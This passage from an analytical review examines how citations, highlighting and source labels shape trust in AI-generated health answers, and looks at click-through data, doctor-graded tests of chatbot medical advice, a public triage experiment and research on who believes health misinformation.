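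The strongest evidence comes from an unplanned case, Google's answer on inflation. That answer and the one on vaccines already contained hallucinations, so Li and Aral had no valid versions to compare and left both questions out of this test. The inflation answer wrongly recommended increasing government spending and cutting taxes, which are remedies for deflation, and cited an article called "7 Ways Governments Fight Deflation". Yet inflation was one of three questions on which visible references significantly raised trust in the answer.

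People who saw references spent about six seconds longer on each question, mostly on the first three. Li and Aral reasoned that people who got a bad link on their first question would be the most likely to notice. But those people trusted the first answer and the later ones no less than others did.

### Health questions

The effect of references was not significant for the vaccine or healthcare question. The healthcare question was whether universal coverage would be good for Americans' health, a political matter, so only the vaccine question resembles what a patient might ask. This experiment therefore gives no direct evidence that references make people trust medical answers more.

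It doesn't show that links have no effect on medical answers either. With about 800 people in each group, a single question is a weak test. Given how widely the ratings varied, if references raised trust by 0.091 on every question, the effect would be statistically significant on only about a third of them, and it was significant on three of nine. A separate test gave some evidence that the effect on trust differed between questions (p = 0.03), but no evidence that the effect on sharing did.

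The vaccine answer also said that a tetanus booster every ten years was recommended for people aged 19 to 26, but the article it cited gave a much wider age range. A 50-year-old who believed the answer might skip a booster, and opening the link would have corrected the mistake.

*Understanding Trust Toward Human versus AI-generated Health Information* (2025) studied medical content, though it varied source labels rather than citations. People gave health information an average trust score of 3.82 out of 5 when the label named AI as the source and 4.04 when it named a human professional. The text itself had the opposite effect. Among passages labeled as AI, those written by a language model scored 3.87 and those written by humans scored 3.76. People may therefore trust a health answer less because it comes from AI and still find its prose slightly more convincing.

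### Who responds to references

References raised trust more among people without a college degree than among those with one. They also had more effect on people who worked outside the technology industry, and more on Democrats than on Republicans.

Overall trust in AI answers followed nearly the opposite pattern. People with degrees, technology workers, Republicans and frequent users of AI trusted the answers more to begin with. References may therefore raise trust most among people who start out doubtful. This experiment did not address the health literacy question of whether less educated people are also less likely to open the links.

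Li and Aral conclude that people with little experience of AI are among those most swayed by references. Their results don't support this, because the effect of references did not differ significantly with how often people used AI.

The sample matched the US population on sex and ethnicity, but only 8.9% of participants were 65 or over, compared with 22% of US adults. Older people have more health problems to ask about, so the average effect in this sample may not apply to them.

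### Highlighting doubtful statements

Developers can also mark which parts of an answer deserve trust. Li and Aral coloured statements green if they had a valid reference and orange if the researchers had found conflicting evidence online. They told participants that green meant Google had probably found similar content and orange meant it had found different content or none. Some answers had both colours and others had only orange.

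Highlighting lowered trust by 0.157 on average, and answers with only orange scored 0.338 lower than answers with both colours. If each version supplied about half of the ratings, the effect of each follows from simple arithmetic:

orange only + both colours = 2 × (−0.157) = −0.314

orange only − both colours = −0.338

orange only = −0.326, both colours = +0.012

These figures suggest that orange highlighting on its own accounted for almost all of the drop in trust, and that people trusted an answer with both colours about as much as a plain one. According to the abstract, however, highlighting makes people less trusting whether the AI's confidence is high or low. No group saw green alone, so its effect remains unknown.

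Lower trust could be a good result here, since the orange statements were the disputed ones. But people rated the whole answer, so the ratings can't show whether they doubted the orange sentences in particular or the entire text. Testing whether uncertainty labels help people spot errors requires a different design.

### One link, five links and random links

In March 2024, Ding and colleagues had 303 participants each ask GPT-4 ten questions of their own through a website built for the study and rate their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. Some saw answers without citations, some with one and some with five. Once GPT-4 had answered, the website searched Google for pages that matched the answer and attached the top results as citations. Each citation was a small number, and the web address appeared only when the user moved the mouse over it. For 87 of the 197 people who saw citations, the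 researchers replaced the addresses with ones from other people's questions.

Answers without citations scored 7.73 on average, those with one citation scored 8.10, and those with five scored 8.17. The difference between one and five was not significant. If social proof means that each link counts as another endorsement, this result fits it less well than the idea that people want only a chance to check. But scores above 8 leave little room for a further rise, and the researchers suggest diminishing returns.

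Li and Aral's line about helpful votes is a purer test of social proof, because it was presented as other people's opinion. The percentages were random, high for some answers and low for others. Answers with low percentages scored 0.213 below those with high ones. The arithmetic used for the colours suggests that a high percentage raised trust by about 0.12, roughly as much as references did, and a low one reduced it by about 0.09, so the average in the table is close to zero.

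To separate relevant citations from random ones, Ding and colleagues fitted a regression, which estimates the effect of each feature while holding the others constant. Having a citation added 0.394 points, and having a random one took away 0.268. A random citation gets both adjustments:

relevant citation compared with none = +0.394

random citation compared with none = 0.394 − 0.268 = +0.126

Random citations therefore kept only about a third of the benefit. The remaining 0.126 has a margin of error of roughly 0.2 either way, calculated from the group sizes and the spread of the ratings. The true margin is wider, because the analysis treats ten ratings from one person as if they came from ten people. In the abstract, the researchers describe the rise in trust as "a result that held true even when the citations were random". The regression doesn't support that claim, because it is compatible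 with random citations having a modest effect or none.

The two experiments seem to disagree about bad links. Random citations lowered trust in Ding and colleagues' experiment, while tampered links made no clear difference in Li and Aral's. The proportion of links replaced may explain this, since Ding and colleagues replaced every link in an answer and Li and Aral replaced one of several. Users could also tell that a random citation had nothing to do with the question by hovering over its number and seeing the address, whereas they had to click a broken link to find out that it was broken.

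### What checking meant in the experiment

Ding and colleagues counted a citation as checked if the user's mouse passed over it. Users did this on 193 of the 1,976 answers with citations (9.8%), and 83 of the 197 users did it at least once. The measure is generous, because a user who sees a web address may not read the page, and a mouse can cross a citation number by accident. Accidents might partly explain why 59 of the 101 people shown five citations per answer were counted as checking at least once, compared with 24 of the 96 people shown one.

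The low rate makes the result for random citations harder to explain. If people could discover a random link only by hovering, and did so on fewer than one answer in ten, each discovery would have to lower trust by nearly three points to reduce the average by 0.268. But when people had checked a random link, they still rated the answer 7.55 on average, about half a point below the average for all answers with citations. Trust also didn't fall on later questions after someone had checked a random link. Part of the difference may be chance, if the 110 people who saw relevant links happened to be more generous raters than the 87 who saw random ones.

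People gave lower trust ratings to the answers whose citations they checked. Ding and colleagues see this as support for the idea that trust means not monitoring, which does predict this result. But they did not control who checked, so the link is only a correlation. Doubt may lead people to check, checking may create doubt when it reveals a strange web address, or a difficult question may cause both. The abstract's wording, that trust decreased "when participants checked the citations", makes the second explanation sound established.

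### What people click in ordinary searches

Browsing records show what people do when they simply want an answer, outside an experiment in which they know they are being studied. The Pew Research Center tracked 900 US adults in March 2025, and its data covered nearly 69,000 Google searches, according to The Decoder's *Pew finds that only 1 percent of users click a source link*. Slashdot's *Google Users Are Less Likely To Click on Links* reports that people clicked an ordinary result on 8% of visits to pages with an AI summary and on 15% of visits to pages without one. They clicked a source inside the summary on only 1% of visits to pages with a summary.

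People also closed just over a quarter of searches without clicking through when there was a summary, compared with 16% when there wasn't (Fortune, 2025). Most of the others must have tried another search or stayed on Google's own pages, since so few clicked a result.

Pew's comparison can't show that the summaries caused the difference. Google shows them mainly for questions, which may need no click anyway, while someone who types a bank's name wants to visit its site. Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, avoided this problem with a randomised experiment in which 1,065 people in the United States installed a browser extension for two weeks in January and February. In one group, the extension deleted AI Overviews before they appeared and moved the other results up. Over 95% of people noticed no change or were unsure.

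Overviews came up on about 42% of searches, a smaller share than Aral and colleagues found with their fixed list of queries. On the searches that triggered an overview, the results were as follows:

| | Overview shown | Overview removed |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks to outside websites per search | 0.38 | 0.61 |
| Searches with no such click | 72% | 54% |

The overviews thus cut clicks by about 38%, which Agarwal and Sen revise to 39.8% in a later summary of the work. The two groups behaved almost identically on searches that triggered no overview, as expected if the overviews caused the change. Nearly all of the effect came from overviews at the top of the page, where Google put more than 80% of them. Overviews lower down made no difference, although Google may place them there for different kinds of search.

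The count includes clicks on links inside the overview, so those links don't make up for the lost visits. Those links accounted for about 8% of all clicks. If that share holds for searches with an overview, people clicked a cited source about three times per hundred such searches, which is somewhat more often than in Pew's data but still rare.

People who kept their overviews did not find searching easier, or the results better, than people who lost them. Clicks fell somewhat more among older users and those more comfortable with AI.

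Click rates are an imperfect measure of how often people check answers. Someone who asks for the boiling point of water has no reason to open a source, and someone who opens one may only want to read more. Neither study reports separate click rates for health questions, on which people might take more care. But if those rates are similar to the overall ones, most people who read an unsupported statement in an overview will never see the page that would have shown them the problem.

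### How people check health answers

When researchers watch people look up health questions, the people seem much more careful. In 2024, Wardle, Urbani and Wang (2025, *Evolving Health Information–Seeking Behavior*) sat with 27 people who thought aloud while searching on Google, ChatGPT and Amazon's Alexa. Everyone looked up whether the herb St John's wort helps with depression, then asked a question of their own. Some of their own questions were urgent, such as whether a jellyfish sting needed a hospital visit or whether to take two antibiotic pills after missing one.

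Almost everyone said sources mattered, and no one reported ending their search at the AI Overview. Five said they skipped it, and one of them remembered that Google's AI had once told people to eat rocks.

That is hard to reconcile with the browsing records, but the interview setting would have encouraged caution. An interviewer sat beside each participant and asked whether they trusted what they read. The researchers had recruited people they knew slightly, three quarters of whom had a university degree. AI Overviews had only just appeared, and the advice about rocks was fresh in people's minds. The interviews are better evidence of how people think they ought to check than of what they do when alone.

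Participants also checked answers without using citations. About half trusted an AI answer more if it matched something they had already seen or heard. This can be sensible, especially if the earlier source was a doctor. But a chatbot and a search engine may both draw on the same unreliable page, in which case their agreement adds no evidence that the answer is correct.

In *Who says that's true?*, Dabran-Zivan, Klein-Avraham and Baram-Tsabari followed 30 people who used both Google and AI to settle everyday dilemmas about science, health and food. With AI, many checked only whether the chatbot had accurately represented the pages it showed. Others were satisfied with a familiar website name. Almost no one asked the chatbot for more evidence or asked why it had picked those sources.

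Comparing the answer with its sources takes effort and would have caught the mistake about tetanus boosters, but it misses the same kinds of errors as a citation audit. People who search for themselves at least see several results side by side and have to choose among them.

### From trust to reliance

Trust ratings are useful for comparing designs. Because Li and Aral kept the text constant, any reliable difference between their groups must come from the presentation. But trust ratings don't measure what people would do next. Participants had no symptoms to treat and lost nothing by believing a wrong answer, and even willingness to share was only a stated intention.

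Even a small average effect of references on trust can matter. As a simplified example, suppose that people act on an answer once their trust in it passes a certain threshold, that ratings follow a bell curve with the spread seen in Li and Aral's data, and that references raise everyone's trust by 0.091. References would then push at most about 3 more people in every 100 past the threshold, or up to about 30,000 in a million readers. The threshold will vary with the stakes. Someone might try a herbal tea if they rate their trust in the answer at 3 out of 7, but want a 6 before they stop taking a prescribed drug.

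People also use answers they say they don't trust. In a 2026 YouGov survey, only 28% of Americans said they trusted AI search (Search Engine Journal, *Only 28% Of Americans Trust AI Search*). Yet people visit far fewer websites when AI overviews appear. In the interviews by Wardle and colleagues, 15 of 27 people used information from AI tools despite their doubts. Many took search terms or ideas from it to look up elsewhere. This mild reliance is often reasonable, but a wrong answer can still misdirect the search.

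Few researchers have measured what people do after getting an AI answer. *Consumer and Patient Health Information Seeking With Generative AI Tools* (Alon and Levkovich, 2026) reviewed 27 studies of people who took health questions to AI. Nineteen measured whether people intended to use such tools, six measured checking, four measured reliance, and only one recorded later actions such as asking for a test or taking a medicine. In the studies that measured checking, people checked occasionally, and more often when the stakes seemed high or the sources were easy to see.

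Trust ratings don't measure whether people act on an answer. In a survey that Wardle and colleagues cite, 31% of roughly 500 Americans who had used ChatGPT for health information said they had changed their medication because of what it told them. Some may have spoken to a doctor first, and some of the advice may have been right.

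## Tests of chatbot health answers by doctors and by the public

Some researchers test a chatbot's health advice by asking doctors to grade its answers. Others have members of the public use a chatbot to decide what to do about an illness, and then score their decisions. A chatbot can get high grades from doctors and still be little help to someone who leaves out an important symptom or misreads the answer.

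### How NOHARM counts severe harm

In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) graded AI advice on 100 cases from ten medical specialties. Each case began as a message from a primary care doctor at Stanford Health Care asking a specialist what to do about a patient. The researchers changed details such as exact ages and test results so nobody could identify the patients. They first posted the study in December 2025, and the latest version covers models tested in May and June 2026.

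To mark the answers, they needed a list of things a doctor might do in each case, wise or unwise. Eight LLMs suggested 17,278 actions, such as ordering a urine test or starting a particular antibiotic, and the researchers merged similar ones until 4,249 remained. They then turned to a panel of 29 physicians. Three of them scored each action from 1 to 9, without seeing one another's scores:

| Score | Meaning | Possible error |
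|---|---|---|
| 7, 8 or 9 | A doctor should do this, and leaving it out risks mild, moderate or severe harm | Omission |
| 4 to 6 | The balance of benefit and harm is unclear | None |
| 3, 2 or 1 | A doctor should not do this, and doing it risks mild, moderate or severe harm | Commission |

A severe error is either leaving out an action that scored 9 or recommending one that scored 1. The levels of harm follow World Health Organization definitions, and all three physicians had to agree that the harm would be severe. If two gave an action a 9 and the third gave it an 8, leaving it out counted as a moderate error.

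The main results cover 20 LLMs and four medical search tools that doctors use. Following the advice exactly could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions. The four medical search tools did best and did not differ significantly from one another.

One case illustrates an error of commission. A 68-year-old woman with advanced melanoma had a serious reaction after an infusion of the cancer drug nivolumab. Her skin turned blue and her blood pressure became unstable, but she recovered and wanted to continue. Gemini 2.5 Pro's plan was to go ahead with the next infusion at a slower rate, after giving her drugs to dampen the reaction. GPT-5.5's plan, which was graded as error-free, was to cancel the dose, contact her oncologist and refer her urgently to an allergist.

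### What the harm rates mean for patients

Nobody followed this advice, so the figures describe potential harm, and only on cases that the researchers picked.

The omission count may also be too high. The LLM graders' verdicts agreed with physicians' about as well as the physicians agreed with one another, but the grading was strict, and steps that an answer implied without stating often counted as missing. Many omissions also concerned counselling and follow-up, which a short answer might reasonably leave to the doctor who asked. Still, omission was also the main weakness of AI Overviews in the audit by Agnoli and colleagues.

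Patients could fare better or worse than these rates suggest. A doctor wrote each question and picked out the relevant history, which most patients can't do. The researchers also made ten variants of each case by changing details that should not affect the advice, such as by adding an earlier illness. Every model did worse on the variants, and patients' own accounts are likely to be full of such details. However, most patients' questions are probably easier than these, which a doctor found puzzling enough to want a specialist's help.

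A doctor who took no action at all would have risked severe harm in 37% of the cases, and this may be the most useful baseline for judging the risk of chatbot advice. The worst model's advice would have cut that rate by a third, and the best system's by more than 90%. Doing nothing is the right comparison for someone who can't get an appointment, but for someone who would otherwise see a doctor, the chatbot's advice should be compared with the doctor's.

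### Doctors with and without AI

The NOHARM researchers also tested this in a randomised study of 101 US doctors in internal medicine, family medicine, emergency medicine and general practice. Each doctor wrote plans for six cases: two without AI tools, two with access to GPT-5.4, and two with any resource they liked.

The score combined two measures. Precision is the share of a plan's recommendations that the experts approved, and recall is the share of approved actions that the plan included. Both give a weight of 1 to actions with mild consequences, 8 to moderate ones and 24 to severe ones. The combined score is

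F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

In an invented example, a case has seven approved actions. Leaving out one of them would have severe consequences, leaving out either of two others would have moderate ones, and leaving out any of the remaining four would have mild ones. The weights add up to 24 + (2 × 8) + (4 × 1) = 44. A plan that includes every action except the one with severe consequences has a recall of 20/44, or 45%, despite covering six of the seven. If everything in the plan is sound, its precision is 100% and its F1 is about 63%.

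Doctors scored higher with access to AI but still below many of the AI systems working alone, partly because some barely used the chatbot. Those who did use it exchanged 1.8 messages per case on average and often left its good suggestions out of their plans. If they had added everything GPT-5.4 recommended, their plans would have scored higher than both their original plans and GPT-5.4.

Besides failing to use good advice, people can follow bad advice. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians made 736 paired decisions on skin conditions with the help of a model that cited passages from its sources. The researchers did not tell them that some of the answers or citations were wrong. The physicians' accuracy improved, but they also relied on the model when it was wrong.

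These results are compatible. The model was right on about 86% of the questions from which the researchers drew the test. Suppose a doctor who gets 70% right alone starts copying every answer, and the doctor's mistakes are unrelated to the model's. Out of 100 questions, the doctor would replace about 26 wrong answers with right ones and about 10 right answers with wrong ones. The doctor's accuracy would rise to about 86%, but about 10 patients would get worse advice than without AI.

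*Patient Education in Bariatric Surgery* compared experts' and chatbots' answers to questions about weight-loss surgery. Reviewers marked 17.3% of the experts' answers incorrect, compared with 5.4% of the chatbots'. They judged 9.8% of the experts' answers potentially harmful or misleading, compared with about 2.7% of the chatbots'. The chatbots included ChatGPT-3.5 and ChatGPT-4, which are now several generations old. The reviewers marked none of those two models' answers incorrect.

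### Questions meant to provoke mistakes

A study that made headlines in April 2026 had much more alarming results, with 30% of chatbot answers rated somewhat problematic and 20% highly problematic, according to BMJ Group. For *Generative artificial intelligence-driven chatbots and medical misinformation* (2026), Nicholas Tiller and colleagues put 50 questions to each of five chatbots, and two experts in each subject rated the answers. An answer was problematic if it could plausibly lead a layperson to an ineffective treatment, or to harm if they followed it without professional guidance.

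The researchers chose cancer, vaccines, stem cells, nutrition and athletic performance because misinformation is common in these subjects. They also worded the questions to push the chatbots towards false claims or bad advice. This is a sensible way to look for weaknesses, and some people ask leading questions because they have read something false. But the researchers acknowledge that it may overstate how often ordinary users get a problematic answer.

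The format of the questions mattered too. Open questions, which typically asked for a list, produced 40 of the roughly 50 highly problematic answers. Closed questions usually had one correct answer. Part of the difference may be that a list of ten diets or supplements gives a chatbot ten chances to include something bad.

The press release gives a figure of 29 out of 50 answers (58%) for Grok in a sentence about highly problematic answers, but this figure probably includes somewhat problematic ones too. If all 29 were highly problematic, Grok would have produced more than half of all the highly problematic answers, which is hard to reconcile with the release's statement that quality did not differ significantly among the chatbots.

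The models were also old. The researchers tested them in February 2025, and PsyPost's *AI chatbots fail medical misinformation test, returning inaccurate and fabricated advice* lists them as Gemini 2.0, DeepSeek V3, Llama 3.3, Grok 2 and ChatGPT 3.5, which dates from 2022. All five companies have since released stronger models.

Later models have done better in several tests, although the questions were different:

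- *Leveraging Large Language Models to Address Common Vaccination Myths and Misconceptions* tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 on eleven vaccine myths. All three rejected every myth, even when the question came from a supposed convinced believer.
- *Performance evaluation of large language models in bladder cancer patient education Q&A* covers 100 answers from five chatbots, including GPT-5.5. None gave harmful advice or contradicted medical guidelines. Omissions were again the main fault, especially in the answers from Kimi and Gemini.
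- OpenAI's own tests, as reported in ICT&health's *How well does OpenAI's GPT-5 answer health questions?*, put the rate of hallucinations on medical questions at 15.8% for GPT-4o and 1.6% for GPT-5.

The whole improvement should not be credited to better models. Even the older chatbots in the test by Tiller and colleagues did relatively well on vaccines and cancer, and worst on stem cells, athletic performance and nutrition. The vaccine myths are also among the most widely rebutted falsehoods on the web, so chatbots have plenty of good text to learn from. A fair comparison would put the 50 original questions to today's chatbots.

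Chatbots can make errors even when the question isn't leading. *The risks of AI-generated health advice* (2026), a medical journal's editorial, cites a test in which chatbots recommended that infants drink water and left out emergency precautions about miscarriage. Even a small error rate affects many people, because more than 230 million people a week use ChatGPT for health and wellness advice, according to an OpenAI figure cited in the editorial.

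### A chatbot with a government address

An answer can also look authoritative because of the site that hosts it. On September 29, 2026, the White House launched America.gov, a chatbot advertised as giving "simple answers only from official government sources." The physician and journalist Céline Gounder asked it 37 questions about autism, vaccines and other health topics, and got both right and wrong answers (Gounder, 2026, *I tested America.gov, the government's AI chatbot, on health questions*).

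The test used 37 questions chosen by one doctor, so it can't establish an error rate. But the example shows that official sources don't guarantee a correct answer. The chatbot's health answers cite agencies under Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the US health secretary. On the day of the launch, Kennedy said that AI can offer "a second opinion that is much better informed than any doctor in the country." If one of those agencies publishes something false, the chatbot may repeat it, and readers who know to distrust an unfamiliar blog may not question a government website.

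### What people decided with a chatbot's help

Studies in which doctors grade chatbot answers leave out the person asking the question. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, a randomised study that *Nature Medicine* published in February 2026, Bean, Payne and colleagues asked 1,298 UK adults to imagine that they had fallen ill at home. Doctors wrote the ten scenarios, which ranged from a common cold to bleeding around the brain. Each included irrelevant details about the person's life, so participants had to work out what mattered.

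For each scenario, participants chose one of five levels of care: self-care, a routine appointment with a general practitioner, urgent primary care, a hospital emergency department or an ambulance. They also named the medical conditions behind their choice. Three doctors had agreed on the right level of care, and four others had listed the relevant conditions. An answer about conditions counted as correct if it named at least one on that list.

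Some participants had a chatbot running on GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, which searches the web. The control group could use whatever they would normally use at home, and most chose a search engine or a website they trusted, usually that of the UK's National Health Service. Each group supplied 600 responses. The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models.

| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
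|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 94.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 alone | 99.2% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ alone | 90.8% | 55.5% |
| People using a model | under 34.5% in each group | under 44.2% in each group |
| Control group | about 47% | about 43% |

The figures for the control group are approximate. The share of controls who named a relevant condition is calculated from the study's odds ratio. Their odds of naming one were 1.76 times those of people using a model. If a third of the people using a model named one, their odds were 1 to 2, or 0.5. The controls' odds were then 0.5 × 1.76 = 0.88, which is a probability of 0.88 / 1.88, or about 47%. For the level of care, 43% is the average over all participants, and no group using a model differed significantly from the controls.

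The models did not help people choose where to seek care, and people who used one were worse at naming what might be wrong. In a summary on their website, Bean and colleagues conclude that "people are better off using online searches or their own judgment." That conclusion is stronger than the evidence, because the groups were about equal at choosing where to seek care, which matters more for safety than naming the illness. Every group, including the controls, tended to underestimate how urgent the problem was.

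The models' own scores on level of care were also mediocre. Llama 3 was wrong more than half the time, even when given the whole scenario. Some of these errors may be due to the test, which forced a choice among five options. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) argues that the format of such tests affects how often a model appears to choose the wrong level of care.

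### Where the information went missing

Bean and colleagues read the conversations to find out why people did so much worse than the models. Information disappeared at two points.

Some of the information in the scenarios never reached the models. When people described the scenario in their own words, GPT-4o mentioned a relevant condition in 65.7% of conversations, Llama 3 in 67.0% and Command R+ in 73.2%. All three rates were much higher when the models were given the full text. In a sample of 30 conversations, 16 began with a message that left out something important. For example, one person with the gallstones scenario did not say where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came. The person added more symptoms later in only 7 of those 16 conversations.

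More information was lost between the chatbots' replies and the participants' final answers. Relevant conditions came up in about two thirds of the conversations, but only about a third of the final answers contained one. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which only 34.0% were on the doctors' list. Participants named an average of 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were right, so they were barely better than chance at picking out the good suggestions. Some judged by tone, and one explained that "the AI seemed pretty confident."

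Difficult prose could have made this worse, though the study did not test that. The chatbots that Tiller and colleagues examined wrote at a level suited to college graduates, and Claude Sonnet 4's replies to vaccine myths were even harder to read.

However, the gap in naming conditions probably exaggerates the loss. One match was enough for full credit, so a model that listed many possibilities had more chances to score than a person who named one or two. Choosing the level of care is a fairer comparison because only one answer was allowed. On that task, the models alone averaged 56.3%, while people using a model averaged about 43%, some 13 points lower.

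Two participants playing the same patient, a student with bleeding around the brain, told GPT-4o about a terrible headache, a stiff neck and trouble with bright light. One got advice to rest in a dark, quiet room, and the other got advice to go to the emergency room. "Very, very small words make very big differences," Bean told The New York Times, in *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026).

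The small difference in wording mattered medically, because only the person who got the right advice had said that the headache came on suddenly, which is a warning sign of such a bleed. But a stiff neck with sensitivity to light can be a sign of meningitis, so the advice to rest was dangerous even without a sudden onset. A doctor would also have asked how the headache began.

The experiment has limits. Participants earned £2.25 and had no real symptoms. Someone in pain might describe it more fully than someone working from a script, or might be too frightened to read the answer properly. Participants also faced no risk of harm, whereas one man developed bromide poisoning after consulting ChatGPT about replacing table salt. The control group could use an unusually good free website, so people in other countries might do less well without a chatbot.

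### Chatbots and web search

*Evaluating search engines and large language models for answering health questions* tested four search engines and seven LLMs on 150 health questions from a collection built for research on misinformation. Search engines answered 50% to 70% of the questions correctly, and LLMs about 80%. Many search results did not address the question. Giving smaller models retrieved documents improved their accuracy by up to 30%.

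This seems to contradict the experiment by Bean and colleagues, in which people who mostly used search did at least as well as those with a chatbot. But the comparison of tools used complete written questions, so nobody had to describe a symptom. It also didn't account for what search users already knew, or for the benefit of going straight to a site they trusted, as many controls did. A good website also lists the warning signs of an illness whether or not the reader mentions them, whereas a chatbot's answer depends heavily on what the user types.

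The choice between a chatbot and a search engine is also less clear now that Google often answers questions about symptoms with an AI Overview. Bean and colleagues collected their data between August and October 2024, when few UK searches returned an AI summary.

### Newer models

OpenAI, Meta and Cohere, the maker of Command R+, have all released stronger models since 2024. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to score higher on medical tests, but they don't know whether people who use them will make better decisions. Even in 2024, a model's exam scores were a poor guide to how well people did when using it. The models sometimes answered more than 80% of standard medical exam questions correctly, while people using them for the same conditions were right less than 20% of the time.

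Testing new models on simulated patients would be quicker and cheaper than testing them on people. Bean and colleagues tried this by having GPT-4o play the patient in 300 conversations. The simulated patients did much better than people, choosing the right level of care 57.3% of the time and naming a relevant condition 60.7% of the time. Their results also didn't show which scenarios people would find difficult. For naming conditions, the scores of simulated and real users were unrelated.

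*The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople-large Language Model Collaboration in China*, a trial registered by Huazhong University of Science and Technology, tested a newer model with 6,360 people and finished in July 2025. According to Veeva's listing, the researchers randomly assigned people to use DeepSeek or a search engine, then compared their decisions with their first guesses, the model's decisions alone and doctors' decisions. The registration does not include the results.

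Until such results exist, the best recent evidence comes from doctors. In the NOHARM study, doctors failed to use good suggestions from GPT-5.4, much as the public did with GPT-4o, but they still made better plans than they did without AI. The gain may be due to the newer model or to the doctors' training, since they know which symptoms to report and which suggestions to take seriously. The two studies differ in too many ways to tell which explanation is right.

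Developers can also change how chatbots ask questions. *Towards Better Health Conversations* (2025) describes Wayfinding AI, a chatbot that asks for missing details so that it can give more relevant answers. The researchers developed it through interviews, tested it on people's own health questions, and report benefits from this approach. Asking for details directly addresses the problem of users leaving out symptoms, but it does less for people who get a good answer and then pick the wrong part of it. Because people's own questions have no answer agreed in advance, these studies also can't show whether people would choose the right level of care more often.

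There is even less evidence that chatbots correct false health beliefs. The three models that rejected every vaccine myth wrote rebuttals that the experts considered accurate, but nobody who believed the myths read them. The researchers note that their ratings don't show whether such answers would change anyone's beliefs or decisions.

### Telling good advice from bad

Bad medical advice would do much less damage if people could recognise it. *People Overtrust AI-Generated Medical Advice despite Low Accuracy* tested whether they can by having 300 people read medical answers written by either a doctor on an online health platform or an LLM. Physicians had already sorted the LLM's answers into high and low accuracy.

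Participants couldn't reliably tell which answers came from a doctor. They rated the accurate AI answers as more valid, trustworthy and complete than the doctors' answers, and the inaccurate ones about the same as the doctors'. This suggests that they had some sense of quality, but not enough to protect them from bad advice.

The study appeared in 2025, and current models probably give fewer inaccurate answers, but their remaining errors may be no easier to spot. For example, a patient who reads good advice on resting a sore leg won't notice that it omits any mention of blood clots unless they already know that a clot is possible.

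## Who is more likely to believe false health information

Most research on who believes false health claims more readily has looked at social media posts, news headlines and rumours about vaccines. Much less has looked at AI answers. The findings could help identify who most needs protection from a chatbot's mistakes, but only if the same people believe both false posts and wrong AI answers.

### Poor judgment or readiness to believe

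A person can believe a false claim because they can't tell it from a true one, or because they tend to believe most of what they read. Suppose two groups each judge 100 true and 100 false health claims:

| | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | All claims judged correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 80% | 40% | 70% |
| Group B | 60% | 20% | 70% |

Group A believes twice as many falsehoods, yet it is no worse at telling true from false. Psychologists separate the two abilities with signal detection theory. They convert each percentage to a position on a bell curve, written z, and subtract:

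d′ = z(share of true claims accepted) − z(share of false claims accepted)

Group A: 0.84 − (−0.25) = 1.09

Group B: 0.25 − (−0.84) = 1.09

A d′ of zero means that someone accepts true and false claims equally often, and a higher d′ means they are better at telling the two apart. The groups here have the same d′ and differ only in response bias, which is their general tendency to answer "true".

Neither a survey nor a test of a training course can distinguish these groups if it includes only false claims. *Susceptibility to online misinformation* (Sultan, Tump and colleagues, 2024) cites a course that seemed to make people better at spotting false news but had only made them more suspicious of all news. If group A became like group B, it would hold half as many false beliefs but also a quarter fewer true ones.

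### What the main studies found

This section relies mostly on four studies. *Why do people believe health misinformation and who is at risk?* (Nan, Wang and Thier, 2022) reviewed 61 studies of health claims. In *Who Is Susceptible to Online Health Misinformation?* (Scherer, McPhetres and colleagues, 2021), 923 Americans aged 40 to 80 rated 24 real social media posts about statins, cancer treatment and the HPV vaccine, half of them false. Sultan and colleagues pooled the raw data from 31 US experiments, in which 11,561 people made 256,337 judgments about news headlines. *Knowledge and Misinformation Regarding Autism Risk Factors* (Perlis, Santillana and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 30,288 US adults from December 2025 to January 2026. About 27% said that childhood vaccines raise the risk of autism, and 23% said the same of taking acetaminophen (Tylenol) in pregnancy, although the evidence supports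 neither claim.

| | Nan and colleagues: health claims | Scherer and colleagues: false health posts | Perlis and colleagues: vaccines and autism | Sultan and colleagues: discrimination on news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older age | Less belief | Less, but clearly only for cancer | Least at 65 and over, most at 35 to 44 | Better |
| More education | Less belief | Less | Little difference | No clear effect |
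| Analytical thinking | Less belief | Less for cancer and the HPV vaccine | Not covered | Better |
| Conservative or Republican | More belief | Not covered | More | Worse |
| Racial minority | More belief | No clear difference | More among Black adults | Not covered |
| Trust in medicine or science | Less belief | Less | Less | Not covered |

The review by Nan and colleagues also links religiosity and conspiracy thinking to more belief in false health claims, and numeracy and subject knowledge to less belief.

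Most of the individual effects are small. In the study by Scherer and colleagues, people whose health literacy was one standard deviation higher rated false posts 0.10 to 0.15 standard deviations less accurate, with the other measured factors held constant. For statins, that is less than a tenth of a point on a four-point scale. Trust in the health care system had a similar effect, from 0.10 to 0.17. A liking for alternative medicine had a larger effect, raising the ratings of false posts by 0.24 to 0.27. Together with education, these factors explained 19% of the variation in belief. The health literacy figure may be too low, because health literacy was measured with two questions whose answers correlated at only 0.31, and a noisy measure makes a real relationship look weaker.

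People who generally want more medical treatment believed more of the false posts. The researchers had expected people who prefer to avoid treatment to be more susceptible.

Politics had a larger effect in the autism survey. After adjustment for age, income and other characteristics, the odds of blaming vaccines were 3.8 times as high for strong Republicans as for strong Democrats. Before adjustment, 42% of strong Republicans and 20% of strong Democrats blamed vaccines. In the pooled news experiments, Republicans' d′ was 0.42 lower than Democrats'. For someone with no bias toward judging news true or false, a fall in d′ from 1.4 to 1.0 lowers accuracy from about 76% to 69%.

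This political pattern may not hold elsewhere. *Susceptibility to misinformation about COVID-19 around the world* reports surveys of 4,733 people in five countries. People further to the right were more susceptible in Ireland, Spain and Mexico, but there was no clear relationship between politics and susceptibility in the UK or, surprisingly, the United States after adjusting for other factors.

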